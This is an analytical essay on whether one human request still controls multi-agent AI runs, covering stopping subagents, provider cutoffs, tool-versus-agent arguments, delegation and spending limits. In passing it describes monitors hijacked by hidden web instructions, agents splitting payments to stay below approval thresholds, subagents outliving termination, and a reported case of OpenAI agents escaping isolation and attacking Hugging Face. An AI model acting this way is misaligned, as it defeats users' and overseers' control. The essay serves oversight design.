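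Isolated copies make file changes easier to handle after a stop. In Claude Code, a subagent can work in a git worktree, a separate folder with its own copy of the project's files. Claude Code blocks subagent commands that would redirect git, the version-control tool, to the main copy, and commands whose effect on the main copy it can't verify. After a stop, the user can review each copy and merge or delete it. In the migration, the 200 changed files would be in separate copies and the original program would still run.

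According to OpenAI, the orchestrator and its subagents share one set of files in OpenAI's Agents API. If 20 subagents are editing when the request is stopped, their partial changes are mixed together in the same folder. A developer who saved a version before the run can restore it, but would lose the good changes along with the bad ones.

Isolation doesn't cover anything outside the copy. If a subagent has emailed a supplier, deleted a row from a shared database or rented a server, somebody has to write a correction, restore the row or cancel the rental. The subagents' transcripts show what needs repair, but a user who stops a request with 20 subagents may have 20 transcripts to read.

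Relaunching a stopped workflow can repeat actions its agents have already taken. If an agent had sent an email but not yet returned a result when the user stopped the run, it may send the email again. When an action must not happen twice, it is safer to have the agent first check whether it has already been done, or to leave that step to a person.

### Stops by the model's provider

An agent needs new output from its model to choose each action, so the model's provider can halt a subagent by not responding to its requests. This works even if the user's software has lost track of the subagent and no parent agent or display still lists it.

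OpenAI has built a central system that can halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The system is for OpenAI's own training, not for ChatGPT users, and the 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and give the order. If each agent takes one action every 3 seconds, 20 agents could take about 233 more actions in 35 seconds, and 1,000 agents could take about 11,700.

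Developers can do something similar on a smaller scale by revoking the key their agents use to reach the model. Every agent that uses the key then fails at its next call to the model, including agents doing unrelated work.

Cutting off the model doesn't end programs that are already running. The four test programs that kept running after Cursor stopped needed no model output, so a cutoff wouldn't have stopped them. A provider also can't cut off agents whose model runs on the user's own hardware.

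## Whether one human request is still a point of control

If an AI system does nothing until somebody asks, people seem to keep a simple kind of control over it, since they can always stop asking. The argument needs four premises:

- Every run begins with a human act.
- The person can foresee roughly what that act will start.
- The person can review the result before starting more work.
- Withholding or withdrawing the request ends the activity.

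Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the engineer Eric Drexler have defended arguments close to this one. Neither stated it in these terms, and both wanted more than a human request at the start.

### Tools and bounded services

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a program that would work out the likely consequences of an action and print them. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied risks from advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool's next instruction is to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", while an agent's is to "Execute Action A".

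Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" to collect data, such as querying Google. The system in the board list example comes close to his idea of a tool because its subagents only search and read. A subagent that sends email or deletes files is an agent by his definition, even if a person requested the work.

In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described AI systems as services that do something "in bounded time with bounded resources". In a report with the same title, Drexler (2019) argued that practically all useful tasks are, or can be, "bounded in scope and duration". Some of these services coordinate others, as an orchestrator does. Drexler accepted that many services are agents, but wanted a system to offer people options before taking any action with a large impact.

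Karnofsky thus relied on a person to carry out the action, while Drexler relied on limiting the task and offering a choice among options. If a product acts on its own, without firm limits or options to choose from, the person's only remaining role is to make the request.

Critics doubted that people would stop at tools. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarizes their main objections. One, from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that systems limited to computation would be less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act. The spread of coding agents supports this objection.

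### Who does the asking

Tallinn raised an early version of the orchestrator problem in 2011. Even if an AI program only answered questions, he wrote, someone could connect it to a "trivial 'master' program" that queried it repeatedly and acted on the answers. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting language models in this way has turned out to be both easy and tempting. Companies sell orchestration as a feature, with a model serving as the master program.

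Each of the 69 subagents on the board list acts only when asked, since it starts with a prompt and stops when it has answered. But the orchestrator wrote those prompts, so every agent in the tree can act only when asked even though a person asked only once. With a scheduled prompt, even the root agent may start without anyone present.

The best reply is that people already delegate this way. Someone who hires a builder may never meet the electrician but still knows whom to hold responsible for the wiring. That kind of accountability requires a record of who authorized what at every step. A single product can keep such a record. Claude Code, for example, logs which call started each subagent.

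Tracing an action back to the user's request is harder when the agents belong to different companies. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user give an application limited access to an account with another service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth handles one handover well, but when the application delegates again, the chain of authorization "loses its anchor". Suppose a subagent asks another company's travel agent to book a flight, and that agent asks a third company's agent to pay. The payment company can check the travel agent's credentials, but it may have no proof that the user wanted the flight. The main technical remedies were not yet in production in April 2026.

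### Foreseeing the size of a run

Someone who submits the board list may not know whether it will start ten agents or 73, whereas a Google Maps user sees the whole route before leaving.

Drexler's limits on individual tasks don't limit the total work done under one request. Even if each subagent's task is limited, an orchestrator can keep starting new rounds of subagents until it finds nothing new. Drexler acknowledged that combinations of services could behave like a single complex agent.

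One remedy is to show the user a script or a budget beforehand. A user who saw the loop in the script could limit it to, say, five rounds, but finding it requires reading code, and products let users skip the review. According to Anthropic, the approval card for a workflow in the Claude desktop app has an "Always" button and shows the workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token use.

A budget is easier to understand, but it limits how much work the agents do, not what kind, so an agent could still pay the wrong supplier in a single response.

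A single request can still be a point of control when the user can't foresee each step, if the whole tree of agents shares a spending limit and a fixed list of permitted tools. The user then knows the worst case however many agents the model starts, just as a parent who gives a child a prepaid card with $50 on it knows the most that can be lost, but not what the child will buy. Without such limits, users have only their experience of earlier runs to guide them, and the model may divide the next task quite differently.

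### Reviewing the result before starting more

A person using a tool sees each answer and decides what to do next. An orchestrator makes many of those decisions within one run, so it may have acted on a mistake several times before the user sees anything.

Karnofsky wrote that developers could eventually let a tool skip particular human reviews of its plans for collecting data "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended". Likewise, the strongest defence of automated review in an agent tree is that a second model can replace the human reviewer once tests show that it works as intended.

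By that standard, the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did, but an early version missed 17% of real actions that exceeded the user's authorization. Karnofsky also wanted the process to be specific to each domain, so good results on shell commands are a weak reason to stop reviewing payments.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, points out that a monitor can fail together with the agent it monitors. Hidden instructions in a web page may hijack the agent, and then hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. Narrow permissions don't have this weakness. A subagent without a payment tool can't make a payment itself, whatever it reads, although it can still return a wrong name for the board list.

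Shavit and colleagues also proposed that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. This is a sensible way to divide the actions in a long run. Edits to a copy of a project can wait for review at the end, but a person should approve an email to a customer before the agent sends it.

Another suggestion is a periodic time-out, after which an agent stops until a person reauthorizes it. In a tree of agents, a single timer would have to cover them all. If each subagent had its own one-hour timer and finished in three minutes, none would reach the limit, and the orchestrator could keep starting new ones all day.

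### Withholding and withdrawing a request

Withholding a request works in principle, since an unscheduled run can't start without one, but it depends on people being willing to hold back. Shavit and colleagues describe a software company that believes a competitor is using coding agents without supervision. The company may feel forced to do the same, even though both would prefer to go slower.

Withdrawing a request after the run has started is less reliable, because the stop command has to reach every agent the run has spawned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists subagents that keep running after their supervisor is terminated as a separate risk, and attributes it to gaps in how organizations track agents' identities and lifecycles. This is arguably an engineering fault that better software can fix. The model's provider can also cut off agents that the user's software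 has lost track of.

Even a stop that works perfectly can leave a task half finished. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people when the user stops it after two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen.

Stopping 20 subagents in the middle of different tasks would require preparing up to 20 fallbacks. If cancellation ends every process that the tree started, it will end the fallback scripts too, so software outside the tree has to run them.

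### Three requests compared

Fan-out weakens the argument in several ways, but the number of agents may not be what makes a run dangerous. Three example requests illustrate this, leaving out the orchestrator's own steps. The first starts 1,000 subagents that each run one read-only web search. The second starts three subagents that can send payments, and each takes ten steps, including two payments. The third starts one agent that runs all 1,000 searches one after another.

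| | 1,000 searching agents | Three paying agents | One searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Actions | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed | 1 million | 165,000 | About 500 million |
| Payments | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The token figures are based on the assumptions that every step adds 1,000 tokens and that each agent rereads its full history at every step. Under these assumptions, the single searching agent looks like the largest run by far and the paying agents look like the smallest.

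The expected loss from a run is

$$E = \sum_i p_i\,L_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that action $i$ is a harmful mistake, $L_i$ is the loss it causes, and $r_i$ is the share of the loss that the user can recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of actions are harmful mistakes, that a bad search wastes $1 of someone's time, and that a bad payment costs $5,000, half of which the user gets back. The 1,000 searches then have an expected loss of $1, whether one agent runs them or 1,000 do. The six payments have an expected loss of $15. They would remain the riskier request unless the unrecoverable part of a bad payment fell below about $170.

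The formula doesn't include the number of agents, but that number can affect its inputs. Suppose the search terms include the name of a company that the user's employer secretly plans to buy. Those terms can't be taken back once they reach an outside company's server. If each search takes three seconds and the user notices the problem and stops the work after two minutes, a single agent will have done 40 searches, while a group with 20 agents running at a time will have done 800.

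More agents can also put more load on shared systems. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the 2.4 million requests came from programs the agents had set to check the queue 30 times per second. A thousand read-only searches could slow down a small company's website. Two agents might also pay the same invoice, because each has its own context.

Drexler expected large numbers of diverse agents to make collusion harder, and similarity among agents to make it easier. Subagents of one request are often numerous and similar. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around their isolation from one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

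In other cases, using more agents lowers the risk. A single agent that both searches the web and sends payments might still have a hostile instruction from step 12 in its context at step 900. A tree of agents can keep the payment tool away from every agent that reads web pages. A misleading report can still reach the agent that pays, so the protection is incomplete.

Reversibility therefore matters most in these examples, and the number of irreversible actions determines how much is at stake. The number of agents mostly affects how quickly mistakes happen and how many happen at once.

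### Proposals for agents that start other agents

Shavit and colleagues discussed subagents in 2023, before they were common in commercial products. They wanted users to be able to stop an agent and everything it starts, so that each subagent would be "gracefully terminatable by the original user". They left open how a company could ensure that agents start only subagents of this kind. They also wanted other parties, including the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the data centre, to be able to stop it, since a user may be unwilling or unable to.

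"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposed that at least one person or organization should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. To make harm traceable, it suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier with information about its user. A bank could require the identifier before a transaction, while agents could stay anonymous in many other settings to limit surveillance. When agents spawn subagents, each identifier would also have to point to the original request. Otherwise, the owner of an overloaded website would learn little from 1,000 identifiers with no visible connection.

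Work from 2026 focuses more on what passes from one agent to the next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), as the delegation chain gets longer, agents can compress the context and misread permissions, and it can become harder to reconstruct who was responsible.

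*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that started it. It also recommends rechecking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry, and never accepting another agent's output as proof of permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) similarly proposes that software evaluate delegated authority continuously instead of relying on a credential issued at the start.

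For example, one payment subagent could be allowed only to read invoices, another only to draft payments, and a third to send up to $500 at a time to suppliers already on file. If the user cancels an order while the third agent is waiting, a check at the moment of payment can catch the cancellation, which a check at the start of the run would miss. Claude Code's defaults are looser, since a subagent normally inherits the main conversation's permission mode, although users can remove some of the subagent's tools.

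Most of these repeated checks have to be automatic, or users will face hundreds of prompts. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which offers guidance to organizations that deploy agents, reserves human approval for significant checkpoints. IMDA, the government agency that developed it, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples and advises organizations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. CMS dates the framework to 22 January 2026, and Global Biz Outlook reports that an update on 20 May gave more attention to the risks of multi-agent systems.

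### Requests, agents, actions or budgets

Each of the three examples has one request, so counting requests doesn't distinguish them. A rule based on the number of agents would flag the 1,000 searches but not the payments. A developer could also satisfy it by giving all the work to one agent. Agents are still a convenient unit for assigning permissions and reading transcripts. Token budgets control cost, but ranking these examples by token use would make the payments seem the least important.

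Human approval works best when people approve individual actions, as long as only actions that are hard to undo need approval. The three agents that make payments would then produce six approval requests, few enough for a person to read each one properly. The 1,000 searches would produce none, though a user with a confidential project might want to restrict the search terms.

Approving individual actions has weaknesses too. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent barred from an action could send a permitted email that persuades someone else to take it. Agents can also stay below an approval threshold. If only payments above $500 need approval, 40 payments of $400 would move $16,000 without an approval request. If 20 subagents made two payments each, no individual transcript would look unusual.

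The limit therefore has to apply to the combined effects of the whole tree. A user could attach it to the request, for example by allowing up to $2,000 in payments and ten emails, but no deletions. This would make the request a much stronger point of control than a prompt alone, because its limits would apply to every agent spawned under it, including those the user never knows about.

Codex's shared token budget shows that software can count usage across a tree of agents, but a payment limit needs a stricter counter. Going over a token budget by a few responses costs little, but if three agents each spent the same $2,000 balance, they would spend $4,000 more than the user allowed. The software would therefore have to reserve the money before each payment, as Khan's software does before each model call.
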